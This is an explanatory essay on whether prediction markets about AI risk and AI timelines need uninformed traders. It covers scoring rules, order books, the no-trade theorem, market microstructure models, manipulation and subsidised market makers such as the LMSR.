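# Do forecasting markets on AI risk need uninformed traders?

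## Forecasting AI risk by crowd, and who pays for the forecast

Forecasting by crowd means combining many people's opinions about a future event into one probability. A system that does this is a *forecasting aggregator*. People now use several kinds to forecast when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, or whether it will cause some specified harm. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the event. In a scoring-rule tournament, they submit probabilities and the organisers score them after the event. In an expert panel, recruited specialists answer a questionnaire.

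Prediction markets have attracted high hopes. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an essay by Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish in Works in Progress, counts the economists Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling among their advocates. It also describes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters decide only what they value, while markets predict what each policy will do. But a market forecasts well only if informed people find it worthwhile to trade, and on the usual view they profit at the expense of people who know less. This is a problem for AI questions, which can be obscure and take years to settle.

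### What the numbers are for

Governments, funders and AI laboratories have to prepare for AI risks before they occur, and they cannot prepare equally for all of them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is an example of the help they want. Its expert panel judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to the accompanying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the estimates cover the next five years under business as usual, and the experts placed most responsibility for the risks on AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

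Some uses are narrower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. That difference would be more useful than either number alone to a government deciding whether to slow AI down. The same experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which matters to a laboratory planning its releases. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that works more as an early warning, helping researchers track whether the world is moving towards a scenario in which AI automates AI research and capabilities surge.

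### Two example questions

A forecast is only as clear as its *resolution rule*, the text that settles whether the answer was Yes or No.

An *AI timeline question* asks when an AI capability or milestone will arrive, often years away. One example is *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, listed in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet app. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The contract resolves to Yes if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI. The listing showed 44%. The rule is short and easy to apply, but a little odd because OpenAI's own announcement would settle the question.

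Similar questions with different resolution rules get very different dates. On Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, about 1,700 forecasters gave a median date of June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap between 2028 and 2050.

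An *AI incident question* asks whether a specified harmful event involving AI will happen by a date. One example is *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. The incident must result directly from an AI's decisions, actions or output, must be one that would not have happened without the AI, and must do $1 billion of damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so a hundred deaths are enough. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post comparing such questions, notes that the damage excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from a weapon that an AI merely helped a human to develop. The version that runs to the end of 2030 was priced at 71%, which is high for an incident question, since most concern rare events.

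### How opinions become a probability

The market contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. When it trades at $0.60, people read the price as a 60% chance, although the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* applies this reading only to liquid markets. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to collect 70 cents on average for every 60 cents spent, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 50% sells, which pushes the price down.

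In a tournament nobody needs a trading partner. The organiser applies a scoring rule, most commonly the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Lower is better, and on this version of the scale the worst possible score is 1. (An older version adds up the errors on Yes and on No and runs from 0 to 2.) The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that honesty gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is

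p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when q equals p.

Under the same formula, small errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. A forecaster who believes 2% and carelessly reports 0% worsens their expected score by 0.0004. In May 2023 two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), opened an AI safety question to which the site's community gave 1%, and it resolved No. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001, and a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. One such question gives almost no evidence about who was the better forecaster, and finding out would take a great many of them.

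Expert panels usually don't score their members' forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the best-known panel on AI, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs as a series of monthly surveys. It includes specialists, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The institute reports each group's median forecast. For the probability of a harm event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Panels typically pay people for taking part, not for being right, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise for a question that closes in 2050.

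### A small trade in a thin market

Many real-money exchanges use an *order book*, which researchers call a continuous double auction. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and a trade happens when someone accepts one. The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the *bid–ask spread* is the difference between them. A *market maker* is a trader or program that offers to both buy and sell, hoping to earn the spread.

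The single price an exchange displays for this list is a convention. Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange, displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, it shows 37%, though a buyer has to pay 40 cents and a seller gets 34. If the spread exceeds 10 cents, it shows the last traded price instead.

Suppose an exchange with these display rules listed the incident question, and the book for Yes shares held only these orders:

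| Order | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 35¢ | 200 |
| Sell | 24¢ | 100 |
| Sell | 18¢ | 100 |
| Buy | 12¢ | 100 |
| Buy | 8¢ | 150 |

The displayed probability is 15%, halfway between the 12-cent bid and the 18-cent ask. One person then buys 200 shares, the first hundred for $18 and the second hundred for $24. The lowest remaining offer is 35 cents. Because the spread has grown to 23 cents, the site switches from the midpoint to the last traded price, 24%. A $42 purchase has raised the displayed chance of an AI disaster by more than half, and the display doesn't show whether the buyer had read a leaked accident report or was acting on a hunch.

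*Liquidity* is how much people can trade without moving the price far, and a *thin market* has little liquidity and few traders. If someone had been offering 10,000 shares at 16 cents, with a bid at 14, the same $42 would have left the displayed probability at 15%. Price distortions in thin markets can also last. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a paper on prediction markets about people's personal goals, cites an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects where there were fewer traders and less volume.

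### Where the winnings come from

An *informed trader* trades because they know more than the price reflects. A *noise trader*, or uninformed trader, trades for reasons other than information about the outcome, such as excitement, loyalty, or wanting a stake in the news. A *hedger* trades to offset a risk held elsewhere. For example, an insurer that would face claims after an AI accident might pay 18 cents for a Yes share it thinks is worth 15, accepting a small expected loss to have money when the claims arrive. Reddy, in *How Prediction Markets Handle Liquidity, Noise, and Manipulation*, counts hedgers among the noise traders. Hedgers do trade for reasons other than information, but they also get protection against a loss.

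How an exchange creates its shares fixes what these people can win from one another. On Polymarket, $1 creates one Yes share and one No share, and after the event the winning share is worth $1 and the other nothing. Polymarket's *How Are Prices Calculated?* gives the case of a 60-cent order for Yes that meets a 40-cent order for No. A dollar goes in, and a dollar comes out to one of the two. Polymarket's *Collateral and Margin* tabulates the result for a contract trading at 40 cents: the buyer can gain at most 60 cents, which is the most the seller can lose, and the buyer can lose at most 40, which is the most the seller can gain. Reselling shares along the way only passes gains and losses from hand to hand. If S is any *subsidy*, meaning money put in by someone who wants the forecast and not the trading profit, and F is the total of fees, then

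sum of all traders' profits = S − F.

Without a subsidy, traders' gains and losses sum to zero before fees and to less than zero after them, so any money a trader earns from information comes from other traders.

An informed trader can earn little from the thin order book. A researcher who has studied AI accidents closely and puts the true chance at 30% would buy the shares offered at 18 and 24 cents, but not those at 35. The 200 shares cost $42 and, by the researcher's estimate, will pay $60 on average, for an expected profit of $18. If that estimate is right, the sellers' combined expected loss is also $18. The researcher can expect to earn no more than this from the market, whether the knowledge took five minutes or five months to acquire.

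Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, a book for professional investors, concludes that well-informed traders cannot profit from trading with one another. Harris adds that people who regularly lose do so because they trade, not because they pick badly, since being systematically wrong takes as much skill as being systematically right. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), most users of prediction markets end up competing against professionals.

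Trading in a forecasting market is zero-sum in dollars, but hedgers and gamblers can lose money on average and still be glad they traded. In tournaments and panels, the organiser pays for the forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Anyone can read a market price for free, but the traders who lose money have paid for it.

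### Three claims in one

Many people conclude that prediction markets need uninformed traders. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"* (2024), compares the informed to sharks that need minnows to feed on. But need them for what? Works in Progress runs the whole chain together: without people who come to save or gamble, a market cannot attract enough skilled traders to create the liquidity that would make prices accurate. The economists Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, whom Reddy quotes, write of "a lack of noise traders (or thin markets)" as if these were one thing. There are at least three claims here:

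1. Without uninformed traders, nobody trades. The basis is the no-trade theorem, a result in financial economics about what happens when every trader is rational and all of them know it.
2. Without uninformed traders, people may trade, but the market stays illiquid.
3. Without uninformed traders, prices are less accurate.

Three or four specialists might trade rarely, across a wide spread, and still arrive at a very good price. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of every trade on that exchange's first-generation system, reports that markets with wider spreads had lower forecast errors. It attributes this to selection, because niche subjects attract specialists, so the pattern doesn't show that illiquidity improves forecasts. It does mean that a narrow spread is poor evidence of an accurate price.

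Hanson objects to all three on different grounds. In his view, noise traders are a free subsidy, and a sponsor who wants the forecast can supply the money instead, for example through Hanson's automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If that works, markets need somebody willing to lose money, but that person need not be uninformed.

The claims about trade, liquidity and accuracy therefore need separate tests. Trading volume can settle the claim about trade, and spreads and order book depth measure liquidity. Accuracy is harder to check because it requires Brier scores over many resolved questions, and the contract on OpenAI's announcement may not resolve until the end of 2029.

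## Theory: what uninformed traders do for a market

### Why informed traders might refuse to trade

The economists Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a *no-trade theorem*, which gives conditions under which nobody trades without uninformed traders. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* gives the example of a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Under those conditions, the trader cannot bet on the report because nobody will take the other side.

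Suppose a researcher trading on the AI incident question finds someone willing to sell a Yes share for 15 cents. If the seller isn't short of money and isn't hedging, they must think the share is worth less than that, perhaps because they know something the researcher doesn't. Their willingness to sell is therefore a reason not to buy. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would never join a club that would have him.

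The proof needs four premises:

1. **Nobody likes risk for its own sake.** Traders never prefer a gamble to its average payoff.
2. **Nobody has any other reason to trade.** Before the private information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, including any insurance they wanted.
3. **Traders agree on what evidence means.** If an AI incident is coming, they all assign the same probability to seeing a given warning sign beforehand, and they also agree on its probability if no incident is coming. They may still disagree about how likely the incident is.
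4. **Everyone's consent is common knowledge.** Each trader knows that the others accept the trade, knows that the others know this, and so on without end.

Under these premises, a trade that everyone accepts benefits nobody, and traders who strictly dislike risk don't trade at all. Milgrom and Stokey prove this by contradiction. Suppose that in some circumstances it were common knowledge that everyone accepted a trade and somebody gained from it. Then it would have been an improvement for the traders to agree in advance to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. But by the second premise, they had already made every such agreement.

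The common knowledge premise is very demanding, as one of their examples shows. A buyer and a seller consider an even bet of a dollar on some event. The world is in one of five states, with these joint probabilities:

| State | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The buyer can't tell state 1 from 2, or state 3 from 4. The seller can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the true state is 3. The buyer knows only that the state is 3 or 4, and puts the probability of the event at two in three. The seller knows only that the state is 2 or 3, and puts it at one in three, so both want the bet.

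Now suppose each trader also considers what they can infer from the other's willingness to bet. In state 1 the seller knows the event is 80% likely and refuses. So a buyer who sees "1 or 2" and meets a willing seller must be in state 2, where the bet is bad, and the buyer refuses. By the same reasoning, a seller who sees "4 or 5" refuses. The buyer in state 3 can therefore infer from a willing seller that the state is 3, where the chances are even and the expected gain is zero. Even slight risk aversion then stops the bet. But a buyer who asks only whether the seller would naively accept in states 3 and 4 learns nothing, and bets. Real traders probably reason about that far, or less.

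The theorem is also only weak evidence, in either direction, about how accurate prices would be, though it is good evidence that perfectly rational people with nothing to hedge wouldn't trade. Reddy concludes that in a market of rational, informed people no trades happen, so nobody contributes their knowledge. But Milgrom and Stokey prove that when the market reopens after the information arrives, there is an equilibrium in which prices move to reflect everything the traders know, without any trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on an economics blog, seems right to object that the theorem assumes prices get there rather than explaining how, since it supposes that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price.

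### Why somebody has to pay for research

Unlike the grain trader's report, most information relevant to a question about AI takes work to gather, such as reading accident reports or testing models. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) asked why anyone would do that work if prices revealed the results to everyone.

In their model, the value of an asset has one part that a trader can learn by paying a fixed cost and another part that nobody can learn. Some traders pay. The others are rational traders, not noise traders, who choose not to pay and infer what they can from the price. Noise comes from random changes in the supply of the asset, which prevent these uninformed traders from telling whether a high price reflects good news or scarcity.

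Without the noise, the price reveals everything known by the traders who pay for information. Each of them would then do better to stop paying and read the price. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and it becomes worthwhile for someone to pay. Neither situation can last, so there is no equilibrium.

One might expect accuracy to depend on how much noise there is. In their main example it doesn't. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and the part of the value that traders can learn. It equals 1 if the price reveals that part completely. In equilibrium,

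1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where c is the cost of research, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. The formula has no term for noise. If n = 1 and ac = 0.1, then ρ² is 0.78. Doubling the cost of research lowers it to 0.51, while doubling the noise leaves it at 0.78. Extra noise makes the price harder to read, which makes research more profitable, so more traders do it until their trading exactly cancels the extra noise. As noise shrinks towards zero, so does the proportion of traders who pay, and trade dries up.

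This strong result depends on there being other traders who could do the research and join the market. An obscure AI question might have only five people who could research it. Once all five are trading, more noise makes the price less accurate in the same model, because nobody else can join to cancel it.

Grossman and Stiglitz also argue that markets whose prices reveal a lot about what traders know tend to be thin, because their traders end up with nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade. So a lack of trading on an AI question could mean that nobody knows anything about it, or that everyone interested already agrees.

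### Adverse selection and the bid–ask spread

The main theoretical reason to think that liquidity needs uninformed traders is *adverse selection*, the risk that whoever accepts an offer knows more than the person who made it. According to *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), the idea began as an informal argument that market makers survive only if their gains from people who trade for reasons other than information exceed their losses to informed traders. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) turned this into a model in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*.

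In a simple model of trading in a Yes share, p is the probability of the event and m is the fraction of traders who already know the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time and trade one share each. Informed traders buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. Uninformed traders buy or sell with equal probability, whatever the price. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart, and competition keeps its expected profit on each trade at zero.

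Call the ask A. An informed buyer arrives with probability mp and costs the market maker 1 − A. An uninformed buyer arrives with probability (1 − m)/2 and brings in A − p on average. The market maker breaks even when

mp(1 − A) = ½(1 − m)(A − p), which gives A = p(1 + m) / (1 − m + 2mp).

The same reasoning about sellers gives the bid:

B = p(1 − m) / (1 + m − 2mp).

At p = 0.5 these simplify to (1 + m)/2 and (1 − m)/2. Some values:

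| Informed traders | Bid and ask when p = 50% | Bid and ask when p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45¢ and 55¢ | 4.1¢ and 6.0¢ |
| 25% | 37.5¢ and 62.5¢ | 3.1¢ and 8.1¢ |
| 50% | 25¢ and 75¢ | 1.7¢ and 13.6¢ |
| 100% | 0¢ and 100¢ | 0¢ and 100¢ |

If half the traders on a question about an AI incident priced at 5% are informed, an uninformed buyer pays 13.6 cents for a share worth 5 cents on average. If all of them are informed, the market maker bids zero and asks a dollar, and no one can profit by trading at those prices.

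A wide spread doesn't make these prices inaccurate. The ask equals the probability the market maker assigns after a purchase, so one purchase raises the estimate from 5% to 13.6%, and a second raises it to 32%. With only 10% of traders informed, the first purchase raises it from 5% to 6%, because the buyer was probably uninformed.

Uninformed traders therefore narrow the spread but make prices take longer to become accurate. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that when m, the informed share of traders, is small, the number of trades it takes to reveal what the informed traders know is roughly proportional to 1/m². If gamblers double the number of traders and none of them is informed, m halves and it takes four times as many trades. But trades arrive twice as fast, so the price takes about twice as long to become accurate. Of the three claims, this model supports the one about liquidity and, if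 the number of informed traders is fixed, counts against the one about accuracy.

Real gamblers also have a limit on what they will pay. In another version of the model, uninformed traders value a share at anything from zero to twice its expected value. Too many informed traders can then close the market, because any ask price high enough to cover the market maker's losses to them drives the uninformed buyers away. A much smaller share of informed traders is enough when the event is rare. The equations imply that a market maker can keep selling Yes shares in an event with a 50% chance until half the traders are informed, but in an event with a 5% chance only until about 12% are. A closed market also tends to stay closed, because the market maker learns what informed traders know only through trades.

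The main assumption here is that informed traders know the outcome for certain. Hardly anyone knows whether an AI disaster is coming, though an employee of an AI company may know about its next announcement. The spread is narrower when informed traders know less, so the 12% limit is a worst case.

### How much an informed trader can earn

Glosten and Milgrom's traders buy or sell a single share. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle 1985) lets an informed trader choose how much to trade, which makes it possible to calculate what research is worth.

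The contract's value v follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation s_v. One informed trader learns v and places an order for x contracts, with a negative x meaning a sale. Noise traders' orders add up to u, which averages zero and has standard deviation s_u. Market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price equal to the value they expect given that total. Kyle solves the model as follows:

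1. Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ for each contract of net buying, so that the price is p₀ + λ(x + u).
2. The informed trader then expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ, which on average moves the price halfway to v.
3. The market makers know that the informed trader will do this and ask how much of a typical order reflects information. The answer that fits both sides' behaviour is λ = s_v/2s_u.
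4. The informed trader's order is therefore (s_u/s_v)(v − p₀), and the expected profit, averaged over all values of v, is ½ × s_v × s_u.

After trading, the variance of v given the price is half what it was before, however much noise trading there is. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader doubles their order, which leaves the total order as informative as before and doubles the informed trader's profit. Noise matters to accuracy in this model because that profit can make it worthwhile to learn v, and the variance halves only if someone has done so.

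Suppose the research costs $5,000 and s_v is $0.20. The trader's expected profit, ½ × 0.20 × s_u, covers that cost only if s_u is at least 50,000 contracts. With less noise than that, a trader who cares only about money won't do the research. If exactly one person could do it, more noise improves accuracy only when it raises s_u from below this threshold to at least 50,000.

An s_v of $0.20 is large for a rare event. Suppose research will either raise the estimated chance of an AI incident from 5% to 8% or lower it to 2%, with equal probability. Then s_v is $0.03, and s_u must be about 333,000 contracts to pay for the same $5,000 of work.

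These are also *net* figures, and small random trades mostly cancel out. If each noise trader buys or sells 100 contracts at random, it takes 250,000 traders to produce a typical imbalance of 50,000 contracts. If they all trade on the same side, it takes only 500, as long as market makers can't predict which side. Informed traders profit more from enthusiasm or panic than from a steady stream of independent guesses. Trading volume alone is therefore a poor guide to how much research a market can pay for.

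The normal distribution is a simplification, since a binary contract ends at $0 or $1 and a normal variable can take any value. It fits better if v is the probability that good research would arrive at, as long as that probability stays well away from 0 and 1. For rare events, the formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. In Kyle's continuous-trading version of the model, the informed trader spreads out their orders, and the price reflects everything they know by the end of trading.

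Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, looked for Kyle's two kinds of trader in data from a platform that paid about $105,000 in incentives over eighteen months to people forecasting geopolitical and financial events. The researchers picked out traders who pushed the price back when others moved it away from where they had last left it, as an informed trader should. Their trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and larger trades helped more. Everyone else's trades made prices slightly worse on average, as noise would. Four sets of markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate gave similar results.

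This is decent evidence that a minority of traders puts the information into prices. It doesn't show that the minority needed noise traders to pay them, because the platform ran a subsidised market maker. The informed traders also weren't a fixed group. The person who most often behaved like one did so in 64 markets and did not in 42 others.

### Trade among people who disagree

The no-trade theorem's second premise often fails, because people have reasons to trade other than private information. One is hedging, as with the insurer that would face claims after an AI accident. Glosten and Milgrom's uninformed traders have similar motives, such as needing cash after losing a job. But predictable hedging does little to hide an informed trader's orders. If everyone knows that an insurer buys 10,000 Yes shares each January, Kyle's market makers can subtract those shares from the order flow.

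Simple disagreement also creates trade. Suppose one person thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2029 and another thinks there is a 20% chance. At a price of 40 cents, both expect to make 20 cents a share. Neither needs private information or has to regard the other as better informed. Theorists say that such people have different *priors*, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. *Learning and belief based trade* states the simplest no-trade result with a common prior, an assumption that rules out such disagreement.

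Milgrom and Stokey's version allows different priors, but it implies that people trade on them once and then stop. They keep trading only if they also disagree about what new evidence means. Say an AI system passes a difficult professional exam. One trader thinks this result is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2029 as if it won't. Another thinks it is equally likely either way. Both have seen the same news, but the first now wants to buy from the second. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, public news leads to trade exactly when people's likelihood ratios differ like this. Traders may be unusually likely to disagree this way about AI timelines, since there are no past arrivals of AGI to show how much a benchmark result should count.

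*Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) models a market in which disagreement also gives traders a reason to do research. Each trader starts with an opinion and a sum of money, decides how much effort to spend on research, and then bets everything on whichever side looks underpriced. There are no outside noise traders, and nobody infers anything from other people's trades. Traders with more money at stake do more research, and their larger bets have more influence on the price. Traders whose opinions are close to the price also do more, because what they find might change which side they take, while those with extreme opinions do none. In a numerical example, the average error of the price is 10 percentage points smaller with research than without it.

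This model still has noise traders, Siemroth's term for people who bet on their opinions without checking them. Disagreement removes the need for traders who know they are uninformed or who trade for fun, but money still passes from people who are wrong to people who are right. The two people trading at 40 cents expect to win 40 cents a share between them, but their combined profit is zero. Confident traders can therefore take the place of gamblers. Many people are confident in their views about AI, although it's unclear how many of them would bet much on a question that stays open for years.

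### What a price means when beliefs differ

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) showed that when people trade because they disagree, the price can be quite far from their average belief, which is what it is usually taken to measure.

Suppose that everyone is risk-neutral and bets an equal sum, and the price of Yes is π. Everyone whose belief exceeds π spends their money on Yes at π a share. Everyone else buys No at 1 − π. The numbers of Yes and No shares must match, so

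(fraction above π) / π = (fraction below π) / (1 − π),

and the fraction of traders whose belief exceeds the price equals the price. A price of 44 cents, as in the listing on OpenAI and AGI, means that 44% of traders think the probability is above 44%. Those traders could all be just above 44% or all certain of Yes, and the rest could all be just below 44% or all certain of No. The average belief could therefore lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², here between 19% and 69%. At a price of 5 cents it could be anything from 0.25% to 9.75%.

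Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that for a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief. This result depends on how traders handle risk. A trader with logarithmic utility, for whom losing half their money hurts as much as doubling it pleases, bets only part of their wealth. With wealth w and belief q, they buy w(q − π) / [π(1 − π)] shares at price π, so their position grows with their disagreement with the price. These positions sum to zero when π is the wealth-weighted average belief. Gjerstad similarly concludes in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* that both the spread of beliefs and traders' dislike of risk affect the price.

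Suppose that in a rare-event market, 90 traders put the probability of an AI disaster at 2% and 10 put it at 50%, all with equal wealth. If they have logarithmic utility, the price equals their average estimate, 6.8%. If they are risk-neutral and bet all their wealth, the price is 10%, about 1.5 times as high, even though their estimates are the same.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper a red herring, because advocates claim that prices predict events well, and Manski didn't show that any other way of combining beliefs does better. Siemroth similarly argues that the important question is whether beliefs rest on information or mere opinion. This defence works well for elections and sports, where past prices can be compared with outcomes. It is less reassuring for the AGI contract, which has no such record, so readers have to interpret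 the price directly.

### When noise does harm

Noise trading can leave prices unchanged or improve them by funding research, but it can also deter informed traders. The standard account is by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990), who called this problem *noise trader risk*. In their model, traders who bet against a wrong price have short horizons. They may have to close their positions before the price corrects, and noise traders may become even more wrong in the meantime. The price can therefore stay far from the asset's value even when that value is certain.

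Suppose a researcher correctly puts the chance of an AI incident at 5% while Yes trades at 15 cents. Buying No at 85 cents and holding it until the question resolves earns 10 cents a share on average. If a frightening video then goes viral and Yes rises to 40 cents, although the true chance hasn't changed, the No shares fall to 60 cents. A researcher who needs the money at that point loses 25 cents a share despite having been right. Anyone who foresees this will bet less or stay away. A fixed resolution date limits the danger, since the price must eventually go to $0 or $1, but it offers little protection when the date is years off.

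Kyle reaches a more optimistic conclusion because his informed trader is risk-neutral and scales up trading to match any amount of noise. Kyle notes that this result would disappear if the trader were risk-averse. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders are risk-averse, and new informed traders absorb the extra noise. Whether noise helps or harms accuracy therefore depends on how much money informed people will put at risk and how many more could join. Siemroth makes the same point about budgets, arguing that a few informed traders can't always outbid many biased ones.

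*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which one rich trader held a mistaken view. This trader moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The error faded, but more slowly when the other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. The simulated traders regularly received new but noisy signals about the true state of the election. People forecasting AGI don't get such regular signals, so errors might last longer in AGI markets.

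### Manipulators as noise traders

Some traders will deliberately lose money to change a forecast. For instance, a company might want the market to show a low chance of an AI accident before a vote on regulation. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) added such a trader to a model like Kyle's. This manipulator has a target price and a penalty that rises with the square of the market price's distance from it. The other traders know that the manipulator exists but don't know the exact target.

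The manipulator's average target has no effect on the price, because other traders allow for it. If a company is known to want a lower number, they discount its selling. Uncertainty about the target acts as extra noise, which raises the returns to informed trading. This encourages traders to learn more, and average accuracy can rise. Hanson's summary, in the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, is that manipulators are in essence noise traders.

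The argument works only if the other traders know that someone may be manipulating and can afford to trade against them. Siemroth points out that Hanson and Oprea's model has no budget limits. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) also uses laboratory evidence to challenge the idea that markets are robust to manipulation.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, describe a case in which manipulation improves liquidity but damages accuracy. Polymarket offered a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. A trader holding that contract could buy Bitcoin just before the deadline to push the price high enough for the contract to pay out. In their model, Bitcoin dealers realise that a late order may come from such a trader rather than from someone with news. The dealers therefore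 face less adverse selection and supply more liquidity, and the Bitcoin price becomes less informative. After the contract launched, net order flow on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds before each deadline rose by about 50%, and part of the price movement then reversed. The pattern largely disappeared once Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average.

Their manipulators moved the Bitcoin price that settled the contract, and a $1 billion accident is harder to manipulate. They also acted in the last few seconds, when nobody had time to respond. If a manipulator pushes down the price of an AI incident contract for months, informed traders have plenty of time to respond. The main obstacle is then likely to be a shortage of people who know enough about AI accidents to be sure the price is wrong.

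## Theory: replacing uninformed traders with a subsidy

Informed traders need someone to lose money to them, and a sponsor who wants the forecast can fill that role instead of gamblers. The sponsor can fund an automated market maker, such as Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* (LMSR), which trades with anyone and loses money to people who know more than its price reflects. The sponsor can also pay traders to post offers in an ordinary order book.

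Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes a case where ordinary markets fail. If only one person has information about an event and everyone else knows they have none, nobody will bet against that person, so the price can't reflect that person's information. A scoring rule works in this case because the sponsor pays the one expert for accuracy. It works less well when ten experts report ten different probabilities, because the sponsor has to pay all of them and then find a way to combine their answers. Hanson proposed letting people take turns using a single scoring rule.

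### How the LMSR works

The rule always shows a current probability, and anyone can replace it with their own. Whoever does so will receive the score that their new probability earns, and must pay the score that the old one earns. The score is b times the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The sponsor chooses b, the *liquidity parameter*. Someone who moves the probability from p to q therefore receives

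b ln(q/p) if the event happens, and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

One of these is a loss, so they have to deposit that much beforehand. They can't affect the score of the old probability, so they maximise their average winnings by reporting what they believe, as they would under the Brier score. Anyone who disagrees with the current probability expects to gain by changing it. The no-trade theorem doesn't apply, because the sponsor has agreed in advance to take the losing side.

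To users, the same rule can look like a program that sells shares. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives its cost function, which for a Yes/No question is

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far. A buyer pays the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of the next small fraction of a Yes share is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

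It follows that each Yes share raises the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1/b.

Suppose b is 250 and the price starts at 50%. Buying 100 Yes shares raises the log odds from 0 to 0.4 and the price to about 59.9%. The shares cost $54.97, or about 55 cents each, because the price rises during the purchase. If the event happens, they pay $100, for a profit of $45.03. The scoring rule gives the same profit, 250 × ln(0.59869/0.5). If the event doesn't happen, the buyer loses the $54.97.

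Suppose a second trader then moves the price to 70%. If the event happens, the second trader makes $39 and the two traders together make $84, the same as one person would have made by moving the price straight from 50% to 70%. If the event doesn't happen, they lose $128 between them, which the sponsor keeps. The sponsor pays when the price has moved towards the outcome and collects when it has moved away, regardless of how many traders moved it.

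### What the sponsor can lose

The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price all the way to the right answer. If the price starts at 50%, this loss is b ln 2, or $173 when b is 250. If it starts at any other price p₀ and the event happens, the loss is b ln(1/p₀), so a lower starting price exposes the sponsor to a larger loss.

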